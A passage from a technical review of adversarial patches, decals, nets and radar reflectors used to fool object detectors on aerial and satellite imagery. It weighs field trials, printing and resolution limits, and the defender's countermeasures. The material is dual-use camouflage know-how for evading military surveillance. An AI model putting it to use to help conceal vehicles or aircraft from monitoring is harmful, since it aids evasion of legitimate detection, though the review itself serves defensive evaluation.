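| Humvee, mAP | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Humvee, recall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The untrained patch had no effect on mAP for the Humvee, while the trained one removed four-fifths of it, so optimisation clearly made a difference. But the detector still found the Humvee nearly as often, so most of the loss in mAP seems to come from false boxes, which Hartnett and colleagues saw clustered on the patch. Recall also counts low-scoring boxes, so an operator's confidence threshold might have dropped some of the Humvees. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a patch like this would not hide a vehicle if placed on its roof, because it would replace one detection with several in the same place.

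Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) ran a similar check in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, using patches meant to hide aircraft. In their digital tests, patches of random noise had a much smaller effect than optimised ones of similar size. They concluded that small patches seem more practical than camouflage nets, because one pattern works on several types of aircraft and covers little of each. However, a net also hides the aircraft from people, while the patches left it in plain view of any analyst who opened the image.

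Shrestha and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which the patch could use only colours their printer could reproduce and had to fit on a vehicle's roof. They compared every result with a control of the same size. Against FCOS, one of their four detectors, the vehicle disappeared from the detector's output in 5.3% of cases with the optimised patch and 4.9% with the control. Across all four, the control accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success, and the patch beat it by at most 2.6 percentage points. Against some networks that label pixels, the margin was as high as 59.6 points, so the result for detectors may not hold for every kind of model.

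These comparisons use noise or plain objects as the simpler alternative to an optimised patch. None includes a net, which would hide a parked lorry from any detector. The case for a patch is strongest when the target cannot be covered with a net because it has to keep moving, or because it is an aircraft that must be ready to take off. A threat model that puts optimised patches first should list which of its targets cannot be covered.

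### A second detector that looks for patches

Even a patch that fools an object detector may give the target away, because another detector can be trained to find the patch. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. He pasted ten existing patches into 1,667 satellite image tiles, varying their size and position at random, as he explains in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, and trained a detector to find them. The patches came from a study on hiding people from surveillance cameras and from the aircraft study by Adhikari and colleagues. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 further images, but these contained the same ten patches as the training images, which makes the high score less surprising.

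He then tried to make patches that were harder to spot. He trained a detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. The detector's mean F1 over the four classes was 0.55. He optimised 24 patches against this detector, covering between 12% and 30% of each vehicle's area. He also varied their opacity, so some of the vehicle showed through many of them. He trained a patch detector on ten of these patches and tested it on all 24.

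| Patch | Share of vehicle covered | Opacity | Vehicle F1 with patch | Patch detector F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and nearly opaque | 25% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Faint, optimised to confuse classes | 20% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| First black-and-white patch | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Second black-and-white patch | 20% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Mean of all 24 | | | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The patches lowered the mean vehicle detection score from 0.55 to 0.38. Larger and more opaque patches lowered it more but were also easier to detect. Because a defender can run a vehicle detector and a patch detector at once, Van Etten measured a vehicle's exposure by the higher of the two scores. By that measure, 19 of the 24 patches left vehicles more exposed than having no patch, and only four left them less exposed.

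Van Etten found that patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles (0.68 versus 0.55). This somewhat overstates the patch detector's advantage, because the vehicle score also falls whenever the detector classifies a van as a car. All 24 patches came from the same program, so the 14 unseen ones were similar to the ten used in training, and the result is weak evidence about patches made with other software. He doesn't report how often the patch detector raises false alarms in scenes without patches, where market awnings or painted playgrounds might trigger it. He also pasted every patch into the images with software, rather than placing real ones on the ground.

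The first of the two black-and-white patches hid vehicles better than any other patch and the second did only about as well as the average, but the patch detector almost never found either. Van Etten suggests it missed them mainly because they lack colour, unlike the ten patches in its training set. Colour can't be the whole explanation, because two of those ten also have "gray" in their names, and four other unseen patches with "gray" in theirs scored between 0.61 and 0.89. An attacker who produces a new kind of pattern may get past the patch detector for a while, and the defender then has to collect examples and retrain it. Van Etten asks how large and varied a library of patches a reliable detector would need.

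### Patches that look like rust

The other reply to Van Etten is to make patches that look ordinary. In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to make their patches resemble rust. Most analysts would not find a rusty area on a lorry or a storage tank odd. They also located the parts of the object that matter most to the detector, which let them use a smaller patch.

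The evidence that this works from above is limited. *Rust-Style Patch* reports digital and physical tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a further experiment on NWPU VHR-10, a set of overhead images. The physical attack therefore succeeded on objects in everyday scenes, which doesn't show that painted rust would still work in images taken from hundreds of kilometres away. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing* also addresses the problem that people can easily see most existing attacks on overhead detectors. It proposes altering the background around the target with a pattern trained to match both the local style of the ground and its overall look.

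Making an adversarial pattern look natural weakens the attack. Shrestha and colleagues optimised one decal with any colour allowed in any pixel, and another that had to be printable and stay close to an ordinary-looking reference design. Against one pixel-labelling network, the unrestricted decal succeeded in 26.5% of cases, the restricted one in 12.7%, and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%. The restrictions therefore removed about three-quarters of the optimised decal's advantage over the grey square.

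A defender should still take naturalistic patches seriously, because they undermine the easiest countermeasure, a patch detector. A detector that flags rust-style patches will also flag many roofs that are actually rusty. A useful experiment would repeat Van Etten's test with rust-style patches and count the false alarms on real rust.

### When the image no longer contains the answer

Adversarial training can teach a detector to find a lorry despite a patch because the lorry is still in the picture. The training searches over the changes in $S$ while keeping the correct answer $y$ fixed. Keeping $y$ fixed is safe with a norm bound of 8 steps, since a person would still see the lorry in the altered image. Some changes on the ground, however, remove the information that makes $y$ correct.

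Suppose a lorry stands under a net and, in a second scene, a stack of crates of the same shape stands under an identical net. Call the scenes $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let $C$ be the imaging chain that turns a scene into an image. If the net is perfect, then

$$C(s_1) = C(s_2), \quad \text{so} \quad f(C(s_1)) = f(C(s_2))$$

for every possible detector $f$. The detector gives the same output for both scenes and must be wrong about one of them. If a fraction $q$ of such nets have a lorry underneath, no amount of training can bring its error rate on them below the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. With 100 nets and 30 lorries, a detector that ignores them all misses 30 lorries, and one that flags them all raises 70 false alarms.

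Putting perfect nets into $S$ would make the detector worse. The inner maximisation picks the permitted change that raises the loss most, which will usually be a full net rather than a patch, so training would concentrate on examples that the network can't solve. The network could lower its loss on them only by learning to treat nets as lorries, and it would then report lorries where farmers have laid nets over crops. Training on perfect decoys labelled "no aircraft" would have the opposite effect, teaching the detector to ignore anything that looks exactly like an aircraft, including real ones.

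Real alterations often fall short of this limit. Analysts recognised the bombers covered in tyres and the lorries covered in stripes, so engineers can label such pictures correctly and train on them. Whether the label is recoverable also depends on the camera. A sharp image shows that a Tu-95 painted on the ground has no shadow, but a coarse one may not. Similarly, Hartnett and colleagues say that covering a stop sign with a plastic sheet changes the meaning of the scene and would fool some people too. They leave whether such changes count to be specified in the threat model.

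A team can check this before training by showing altered images to experienced analysts without telling them what the object is. If the analysts can name it, the alteration is a reasonable candidate for $S$. If they do no better than chance, it probably isn't, although a network may occasionally pick up cues that people miss. Nets can also be labelled as a class of their own. The detector then marks where the nets are without classifying what is underneath, and analysts can examine those places by other means, such as radar, thermal images or a series of pictures over several weeks.

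Even when the label can be recovered, training takes time. At the same 2024 event, Moore complained that a model that needs six months to learn about tyres is of little use if the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted the people who notice a change to be able to label new images themselves and have the model retrained on them. For a team that expects conventional deception, the time it takes to retrain the detector after first seeing a new alteration may matter as much as the choice of $S$.

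## How a painted or printed object turns into pixels

To train a detector on painted or printed objects, a team has to work out what those objects look like in an image. The attacker chooses ink and paper, but the network receives only a grid of brightness values. The camera and processing software discard most of what the attacker drew, and the amount lost depends mainly on the ground sample distance.

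### Counting the pixels a patch can reach

The roof patch that Du and colleagues printed measured 1.189 by 0.841 m, the size of an A0 poster. Dividing each side by the ground sample distance gives its length in pixels, which the table lists for the patch and for the 4.5 by 1.8 m car from the earlier example. The 15 cm column matches the resolution of the aerial photographs in COWC (Cars Overhead With Context), the dataset on which Du and colleagues trained their detector.

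| | 30 cm per pixel | 15 cm per pixel | 5.6 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical camera | Sharpest commercial satellites | Aircraft | Drone about 40 m up |
| Car, in pixels | 15 × 6 | 30 × 12 | 80 × 32 |
| Patch, in pixels | 4.0 × 2.8 | 7.9 × 5.6 | 21 × 15 |
| Area of the patch, in pixels | 11 | 44 | 319 |
| Share of the car | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Colour values the patch can set | 33 | 133 | 957 |

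The car and the patch shrink together, so the patch still covers the same share of the car, but the number of pixels the attacker can use falls from 319 to 11. Du and colleagues optimised a pattern of 200 by 160 cells, which has 96,000 colour values, and a 30 cm image has room for about 33 of them. Van Etten described his patches by the share of the vehicle they covered, but a defender can't work out from that share alone how much of the pattern reaches the network.

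The patch usually fills fewer than 11 pixels completely, because it rarely lines up with the pixel grid and the pixels on its border record a mixture of patch and roof. If the car stands parallel to the rows of pixels, the patch typically touches 20 pixels at 30 cm, and at most six of those contain only patch. Czaja and colleagues treated every pixel in their simulation as either all patch or all scene. That matters little for the 30 to 50 m wide squares they tested, but it would badly misrepresent an A0 sheet photographed from orbit.

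Thin objects lose more contrast. The strips that Du and colleagues laid around cars were only 20 cm wide, which is less than one pixel at 30 cm per pixel. If a strip's ink differs from the tarmac by 150 brightness steps, the pixels along it change by at most 100, and by less where the strip straddles two rows.

Colour also loses more detail than brightness, and pansharpening doesn't restore it. At Pléiades Neo's 1.2 m colour resolution, the A0 sheet is just under one pixel long and 0.7 pixels wide. An attacker can still produce a coarse pattern of light and dark, but its reds and greens blend with each other and with the roof paint.

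The ground sample distance to use in all of these calculations is the one at the network's input, which may be coarser than the camera's. The software that Czaja and colleagues used resized every scene to 229 by 229 pixels, so a site 300 m across would have 1.3 m pixels even if the original image was sharper. Their successful patches tended to cover more pixels than the unsuccessful ones. Stadiums and shopping malls, which probably fill larger scenes, were among the hardest places to attack.

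### Detail finer than a pixel

A pixel records roughly the average of the light from its square of ground. Shrestha and colleagues turn this into a limit on the pattern, the band limit, with the formula

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s},$$

where $R$ is the number of cells along one side of the pattern, $g$ is the ground sample distance in metres and $s$ is the side of the printed patch in metres. The result, $\rho$, is the number of cells that fit along one pixel. They used $R = 256$, $g = 0.056$ and $s = 2.0$, which gives $\rho = 7.17$, so each pixel averages about 51 cells. If the attacker fills those cells with a fine black-and-white chequerboard, the pixel comes out grey, just as it would if the decal were plain grey there.

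Stripes stay distinct in the image only if each light or dark stripe is at least one pixel wide. At 5.6 cm per pixel, the A0 sheet fits about 21 such stripes along its length. At 30 cm per pixel it fits four, and four of the 15 cm blocks that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used for practical camouflage would merge into each pixel.

Shrestha and colleagues build this limit into the optimisation. Their software blurs the decal by an amount that depends on $\rho$ before pasting it onto a vehicle, so the optimiser gains nothing from detail that the camera would lose. A defender who generates patches for training can do the same to avoid wasting computation on patterns that the camera could not record.

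Their results by flying height suggest how much pixel size matters. The table covers a 2 m decal in rendered images taken from almost directly overhead. The attackers had full knowledge of the target, SegFormer-B0, a network that labels each pixel. The two middle columns follow from the focal length of the simulated camera.

| Height of camera | Ground per pixel | $\rho$ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
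| 19–30 m | 2.7–4.2 cm | 3.4–5.4 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 4.2–5.6 cm | 5.4–7.2 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 5.6–7.0 cm | 7.2–9.0 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 7.0–8.9 cm | 9.0–11.3 | 3.6% |

From the top row to the bottom, the pixels become a little more than twice as coarse and the success rate falls by a factor of 19. An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline comes from the optimised pattern losing its effect. Lost detail may not be the only cause, since the decal also covers fewer pixels as the camera climbs. The test images also came from only three vehicles. In a 30 cm satellite image, the same decal would have a $\rho$ of 38 and be less than seven pixels wide, far outside the tested range.

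Smaller decals did much worse. A 1.2 m decal, about as long as the A0 sheet, succeeded against the same network in 4.2% of cases when any colour could go in any cell. It succeeded in 0.1% when it had to obey the band limit, use smooth areas of printable colour and resemble an ordinary design. Shrestha and colleagues don't say how much of that drop the band limit alone caused, because they considered their runs with intermediate sets of constraints too short to be reliable.

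### A 48 m patch on a 1.2 m sheet

A patch can also fail because its designers optimise it at one size and print it at another. Hartnett and colleagues optimised a patch of 160 by 160 pixels on xView, a collection of satellite images with 0.3 m pixels, so the patch represented a square of ground 48 m wide. They then printed it on a sheet 4 feet (1.22 m) wide, about a fortieth of that width.

The band-limit formula gives the same number, since $160 \times 0.3 / 1.22$ is about 39. In a satellite image, each pixel would span 39 cells of the printed pattern, and the whole sheet would be four pixels wide. For the patches optimised on COWC, which have the same pixel dimensions but use 15 cm image pixels, the factor is about 20.

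They filmed the sheets from a drone, whose images have much finer pixels than a satellite's. But for the sheet to fill 160 pixels, each pixel would have to cover 7.6 mm of ground, and a video frame 1,920 pixels wide would span less than 15 m. They shot most of the footage from 400 feet (about 120 m), where a drone camera normally captures a much wider view. The scale also changed whenever the drone climbed or descended.

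To test how much scale error a patch could tolerate, they resized patches in image files. In their published example, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. They suspect that scale is the main reason their printed patches failed from the air, though they had no direct way to test this.

A team reading a study of composited patches can check for this mistake by multiplying the patch's width in pixels by the ground sample distance. If the result is wider than a vehicle, the study provides no evidence about a patch on a vehicle's roof.

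### Ink and paper

A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. Du and colleagues discouraged unprintable colours with a non-printability score, which they added to the quantity that the optimiser tries to make small:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \| p_{u,v} - c \|.$$

The score is the sum, over all cells of the patch $P$, of the distance from the cell's colour $p_{u,v}$ to the nearest colour in a list $C$ of printable colours. Du and colleagues took the list from an earlier study of printed patches.

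Shrestha and colleagues measured their own printer's colour error by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing the scanned colours with the originals. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable. Mean chroma, a measure of how vivid colours are, fell from 60.1 to 32.7.

They then optimised two decals with the same settings except for the colours allowed. One could use colours spread evenly over the full range of a screen, and the other could use only colours the printer had produced. They ran each optimisation three times. The table gives average success rates, with an ordinary decal of the same size as the control.

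| Network | Screen colours | Printable colours | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (labels pixels) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (labels pixels) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg (labels pixels that match a text prompt, here "a car") | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| FCOS (detector) | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Duller colours made the attack stronger against some networks and weaker against others. Against the two detectors, the printable inks removed more than half of an already small advantage over the ordinary decal. Tests with eleven more palettes left this pattern unexplained, since neither the number of inks nor their vividness accounted for it. With three palettes that matched the printer's in number, lightness and vividness but had randomly chosen hues, success rates against SegFormer-B0 ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. A defender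 therefore shouldn't assume that printing weakens every attack by a fixed amount.

These figures come from simulation, in which the network received the decal's screen colours directly. Printing the decal would have shifted its colours, with unknown effect. Paper also reflects sunlight. Hartnett and colleagues chose matte paper for their main patches, but bright sun still caused glare on the vehicle, and the dust the vehicle raised distorted the patch's pixel values.

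### Haze, light and viewing angle

Haze reduces the contrast between inks. In a simple model, the brightness $v$ that reaches the camera is

$$v = t\,r + (1 - t)\,a,$$

where $r$ is the brightness of the surface in clear air, $a$ is the brightness of the haze and $t$ is the fraction of light that gets through. Suppose white ink has a brightness of 200 and black ink 30. With $t = 0.7$ and $a = 220$, the camera records 206 and 87, so the gap shrinks from 170 steps to 119. Software can stretch the contrast afterwards, but this also amplifies the noise of the sensor.

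Du and colleagues tested the effect of weather by adding artificial snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves to their images. On pictures of a car park, a composited roof patch removed on average 88% of a car's objectness score in ordinary images and 77% in images with weather. Patches of random colours removed 51% and 29%. A patch optimised with weather effects included did worse than the one optimised without them even in bad weather, removing 69%, and they could not explain why. They added the weather using software that draws such effects on pictures of roads, and their cameras were 40 to 60 m from the cars, so these results are weak evidence of how haze between the ground and a satellite would affect a patch.

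A patch on a flat roof appears 13% shorter in one direction when seen from 30 degrees off vertical, and half as long at 60 degrees. In the simulations of Shrestha and colleagues, the attack's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to 7.4% between 30 and 40 degrees, and to zero beyond 60. They had optimised the decal only on images within 8 degrees of vertical, so an attacker who expected slanted views might do better. The success rate varied less with time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%.

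Czaja and colleagues kept only satellite images taken less than 30 degrees off vertical, with at most a fifth of the scene under cloud and the sun at least 60 degrees above the horizon. They argue that larger viewing angles matter less to an attacker because they already make images harder to analyze. Their success rates were therefore measured under good photographic conditions.

### Resampling and compression

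Any resampling during orthorectification, pansharpening and tiling blurs the boundaries between the few pixels of a patch. Resampling may also explain part of the 89.5% result, because resizing an image changes almost every pixel value as well as the scale. A patch that depends on exact values would then fail at any size other than the one its designers chose.

Compression discards fine detail and often stores colour more coarsely than brightness. Zhuang and colleagues found that JPEG compression undid most of their faint pixel-level attacks. A printed patch captured by the sensor has already lost its fine detail, so it probably loses less at this stage. Neither Du and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues simulated compression. A team can measure the loss on its own system by pasting a patch into images before these steps, rather than into finished tiles, and then running its usual processing.

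### Expectation over transformation

Researchers handle most of these losses with expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017. Instead of optimising a patch for one picture, they optimise its average effect over many randomly altered versions. In the notation used earlier for patches, the attacker solves

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\; t \sim T} \big[ L(\theta, (1 - m_t) \odot x + m_t \odot t(p), y) \big],$$

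where $t$ is a random change to the patch, such as a new size or brightness, $T$ is the range of changes to draw from and $m_t$ marks where the altered patch lands. At each step the software draws an image and a change, pastes the altered patch in, runs the network, and adjusts the patch to raise the loss slightly. After many thousands of steps, the patterns that remain are those that work under most of the changes.

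The result depends on what the researchers put into $T$, and they have put in very different things:

| | Size | Rotation | Light and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Random, close to the printed size | Up to 20 degrees either way | Random brightness, contrast and noise |
| Hartnett and colleagues | From half to double, for one patch of eight | None | None |
| Czaja and colleagues | Set from the ground sample distance of each image | None | Whatever differed between real images of the site |
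| Shrestha and colleagues | Exact, from rendered scenes | Exact, from rendered scenes | Random paper, ink, gloss and lighting |

Hartnett and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from randomly varying the patch's size. This is weak evidence against the method, because they varied the size only from half to double, while the printed sheet was 40 times smaller than the simulated patch. Czaja and colleagues caution that modelling every physical effect precisely is unrealistic in most cases.

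Averaging also weakens the patch in any one picture. Shrestha and colleagues' single-image decals succeeded more often than the one decal made for all the pictures. They also removed more of the vehicle from the network's output, erasing 26.2% of its pixels outside the decal, compared with 3.0% for the shared decal. Published pictures in which a small patch makes a whole vehicle vanish may therefore show a patch made for that one picture.

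A defender who generates patches for adversarial training has to choose $T$ too. If the range is too narrow, the training patches won't resemble what a camera records. If it is too wide, the patches will be weak, and the detector will learn little from them.

### More than one pass

Czaja and colleagues simulated an attacker who has to use one pattern for every satellite pass. They used 66 sites, each photographed at least eight times, and tried to make a whole-scene classification network give a chosen wrong answer, such as "hospital" for a place of worship. A 50 m patch designed from one picture of the site succeeded in 19.2% of pictures, and one designed from four pictures succeeded in 53.1%. With 30 m patches, the rates were 11.9% and 31.3%.

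Each patch's score covers the whole series, including the pictures used to design it, which inflates the scores of patches made from four pictures. Small changes between pictures could still make a patch fail. One patch made the network label a helipad as an office building in one picture but had no effect in another that looked almost the same.

The improvement suggests that old pictures of a site help an attacker, and anyone can buy many such pictures from commercial archives. A threat model should therefore assume that the attacker has them, unless the site is new.

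Repeated passes also help the defender if the target stays put. If a patch hid a parked lorry in 70% of pictures and the pictures were independent, it would hide the lorry in all of five pictures only 17% of the time. Real pictures are not independent, partly because many imaging satellites cross a given place at about the same local time. The sun is then in a similar position, so a detector that misses the lorry once is more likely to miss it again. A team can estimate the real figure by compositing one patch into a dated series of images and counting how often the detector misses the object in every image.

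### Cameras with more colour bands

Some satellites record four, eight or more bands, including near-infrared light that people can't see. An attacker can't choose the brightness of a surface in each band separately, because each material has a fixed set of values. If a pixel contains several materials, its value in band $b$ is roughly

$$v_b = \sum_k a_k \, r_{k,b},$$

where $a_k$ is the share of the pixel that material $k$ covers and $r_{k,b}$ is the brightness of that material in band $b$. The attacker can choose the materials and their shares but not the individual $r$ values. A green ink may match grass in visible light and still look much darker than grass in the near infrared, where leaves reflect strongly.

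Simulated attacks that let the optimiser pick any value in every band overstate what someone with a printer can do. Czaja and colleagues pointed out this constraint but used only visible colours in their experiments, although their dataset also included images with four and eight bands. A team whose detector uses extra bands would need to measure the reflectance of likely paints, papers and nets in those bands to set a realistic limit. It would also need to recalculate the object's size in pixels, because the extra bands usually have coarser resolution than the black-and-white one.

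### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites form images from the echoes of their own microwave pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. A pixel's brightness depends on the shape, material and angle of the surfaces it covers. A layer of ink is thousands of times thinner than the radar wavelength, so a printed colour pattern has almost no effect on the image.

An attacker would have to change what reflects the radar pulses. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated corner reflectors, which are three metal plates joined at right angles. They send a pulse back the way it came and show up as a bright point. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would look from and could aim the reflectors that way. *SAIPAS* instead searched for an arrangement that worked on average over many directions, which is expectation over transformation with the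 viewing angle as the random element.

Each reflector's echo was calculated, passed through the steps by which a radar forms an image, and added to real images from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s with ten types of vehicle. Four reflectors fooled AConvNet, a small network for recognising radar targets, in 69.1% of cases. The attack was white-box, and the attacker also knew the radar's technical specifications.

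That figure comes from a narrow test. Every MSTAR image has one vehicle near its centre, and the network only names the vehicle's type. A detector has to find the vehicle in a large scene, and extra bright points could make that easier. Adding the echoes to an existing image also doesn't account for anything a reflector would block. Lemeire and colleagues report that no published attack of this kind has yet been tested with a real radar flight.

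The threat model for a radar image detector should therefore include reflecting objects and nets or coverings that absorb microwaves, but it can leave out printed patches. If a team uses radar to check its optical detector's findings, the attacker has to fool both sensors with one arrangement of objects. In 2018, Czaja and colleagues suggested studying attacks on several sensors at once. Lemeire and colleagues tested only radar.

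## What field trials of printed patches have found

Two teams have put printed patches on full-size vehicles and filmed them from above. Du and colleagues lowered the detector's scores for every car they tested, in one case by four-fifths. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which their patches worked. Three other teams used scale models, which cost far less but leave out the aircraft, the weather and most of the distance. The table covers every test except the one by Lian and colleagues, who used scaled-down scenes.

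| Test | Camera | Detector | Patched targets | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, side street | Tenth floor of a building, 40 m up | YOLOv3 | Two cars | 4,699 frames with patches, 526 without | Scores fell by 25% to 80% |
| Du and colleagues, car park | Drone at 60 m | YOLOv3 | Three cars | 1,084 frames with patches, 1,042 without | Scores fell by 25% to 79% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m) | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | One Jeep | 22 videos | No successful frame |
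| Shrestha and colleagues | Still camera, scaled to imitate 12 to 49 m | RetinaNet | Two die-cast vehicles | 24 pairs, with and without the decal | No success in the 21 pairs that counted |
| *ColorFD* | Fixed camera | YOLOv5u | Four alloy aircraft models | Before-and-after pictures | Detector missed every patched model |

All of these tests compared patched vehicles with the same kind of vehicle without a patch. None of the teams reports photographing a printed sheet of random colours or a plain sheet, so the physical results can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of putting a sheet of paper on a car.

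### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 m

Du and colleagues first photographed two sites without patches, taking 843 pictures of a side street from the building and 565 drone pictures of a car park with about 400 spaces. They ran their car detector on these pictures, deleted its false alarms by hand, and optimised patches for each site to lower the detector's scores for the cars it had found there. They then printed the patches on coated paper, fixed them on or around cars under their control, and filmed the same sites at 25 frames per second.

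The footage has 7,351 frames and lasts just under five minutes. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the number of independent observations is much closer to the number of cars and conditions than to the number of frames. The street footage without patches lasts only 21 seconds.

The score ratio measures the patch's effect by dividing a car's average objectness score over the frames with the patch by its average over the frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the car kept a quarter of its usual score, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

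| Site and patch | Conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, sheet on roof | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, sheet on roof | Parked, shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, sheet on roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Street, strips on the ground | Parked, sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, sheet on roof | Parked, sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
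| Car park, sheet on roof | Parked, shade | – | – | 0.208 |

The table has gaps because such trials are hard to run. The team needed approval from the aviation authority and enough people on site, and could not control the weather. As a result, the car park figures don't show whether the blue car's patch worked so well because of the shade or because of the car.

The strips had worked better in the team's composited tests, where strips around a car in pictures of the street removed 81.4% of its objectness score and a roof sheet removed 71.2%. Outdoors, the printed roof sheets removed between 66% and 80%, about what the composites had predicted, but the strips removed only 57% for the grey car and 25% for the white one. In the car park, the same method of compositing overstated the effect of the roof patches. The composited patches had removed 88%, while the printed ones removed 79%, 49% and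 25%.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that a roof patch works better outdoors because it stays aligned with the car, while strips on the ground are sensitive to viewpoint, partial occlusion and small placement errors. Nobody has tested this explanation. Movement can't be the reason, because the cars were parked whenever the team filmed the strips. Shadows could be, because the team filmed the strips only in sunlight. With the sun halfway up the sky, a car 1.5 m high casts a shadow about 1.5 m long, which could fall across a strip beside it. In digital tests, software pastes the strip on top of any shadow already in the picture. The strips were also only 20 cm wide, so they covered few pixels.

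A patch hides a car only if it lowers the car's score below the detection threshold, which is usually 0.5. In the team's published example from the street, the unpatched car scored 0.914. If that was typical, a ratio of 0.343 would lower the score to about 0.31 and hide the car. A ratio of 0.748 would lower it only to 0.68, and the car would still be detected. By the same estimate, the roof patches in the car park hid the blue car, probably left the white car visible, and brought the grey car to about 0.46, just under the threshold.

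An average score can also hide changes between frames. Suppose that two cars normally score 0.9, and that with patches one scores 0.45 in every frame while the other alternates between 0.85 and 0.05. Both have a score ratio of 0.5, but the first never exceeds the threshold and the second exceeds it in half the frames. The team therefore also plotted how often each car's score exceeded various thresholds, compared with the same car without a patch. Someone watching live video would notice the second car almost at once, but a satellite usually takes only one picture per pass, so it might miss the car.

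### A desert trial with no successful frame

Hartnett and colleagues filmed on a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, Joshua trees and strong sun. A drone photographer followed a Jeep Wrangler as it drove, sometimes climbing, descending or swooping towards it. The team printed patches on several materials, from A5 office paper to matte sheets 4 feet square, then fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran all four detectors on the footage that contained patches.

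The researchers looked for two effects they had seen in image files, a cluster of false boxes on the patch and missed detections of real objects near it, but found neither. In their published frames, the detector trained on satellite images still detected the Jeep with a patch on its roof, labeling it a truck or a haul truck. In one close-up it labeled the Jeep a building, which they attribute to the scale of the picture.

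They did not count frames or compare scores, and they describe some of their evaluations as qualitative, so they could have missed a moderate drop in the Jeep's score. By their standard, Du and colleagues' attack on the white car in the car park would also have failed, because the car's score fell by a quarter but probably stayed above the threshold. The two trials' results differ partly because the teams measured different things.

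The team then checked whether a printing mistake could explain the failure. The detector drew many false boxes on close-up phone photos of the sheets but none on a picture of a white wall, so the printed pattern could still affect it. In a phone photo of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, the false boxes on the patches disappeared. When the team used software to paste a patch into one of the desert pictures, the patch worked. The desert scenery is therefore an unlikely cause, but the size of the patch in the picture, the lighting and the printing remain possible causes.

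The detectors were not strong. The one trained on satellite images had an mAP of 0.05 on its own test set, compared with 0.22 for the baseline released by the organisers of the competition that produced those images and 0.28 for the winner. Hartnett and colleagues trained each detector for between one and eight hours on a single graphics card. They argue that many real users will have similarly modest detectors, running in places unlike those in the training data. That may be true, but weak detectors can't account for the whole result, because the fourth detector, trained on drone footage of a Humvee in the same state, had an mAP of 0.71.

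### Tests on scale models

A photograph doesn't record how large an object is. If a vehicle of length $L$ is at distance $d$ from a camera with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, its image is

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{f L}{d}$$

pixels long. A model at one-thirtieth scale photographed from 1.3 m therefore covers as many pixels as a real vehicle from 40 m. Shrestha and colleagues used this relation to test a printed decal on two die-cast vehicles, indoors and on a driveway, under three kinds of light. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from the same position, which is a tighter comparison than Du and colleagues could make with separate videos.

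Their camera positions corresponded to heights between 11.6 and 49.0 m. In 21 of the 24 pairs, the height fell within the range of their simulations, and RetinaNet still detected the vehicle in all 21. They then calculated the highest success rate that would be consistent with no successes in $n$ attempts, at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133.$$

Their simulation predicted a success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead. That is below the bound, so the test does not show that the printed decal did worse than the simulated one. At a true rate of 0.121, all 21 pairs would fail in about one test out of fifteen. The bound is also too low, because the formula assumes independent attempts and the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one attempt ($n = 7$) gives a bound of 0.35. The team estimates that resolving a rate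 of 0.121 would take roughly a hundred pairs.

Over the 21 pairs, the decal lowered the detector's score by 0.024 on average. Nearly all of that came from one camera position, and without it the average drop was 0.003. The one physical success was in one of the three excluded pairs, in which the camera was closer than in any simulation, and the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the simulated result that attacks grow stronger at low heights, though it is a single picture.

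The test also used the kind of model the decal was weakest against. In simulation, the decal's advantage over an ordinary one against RetinaNet was 1.7 percentage points, or about a third of one vehicle over 21 pairs. It did far better against some networks that label pixels, but the team couldn't test those physically because the network they tried outlined the undecorated toy vehicles well enough in only 5 of 24 pictures. Shrestha and colleagues write that their bound should not be cited for full-size vehicles outdoors, because scaling doesn't reproduce full-size paint, the air between camera and vehicle, or a moving aircraft.

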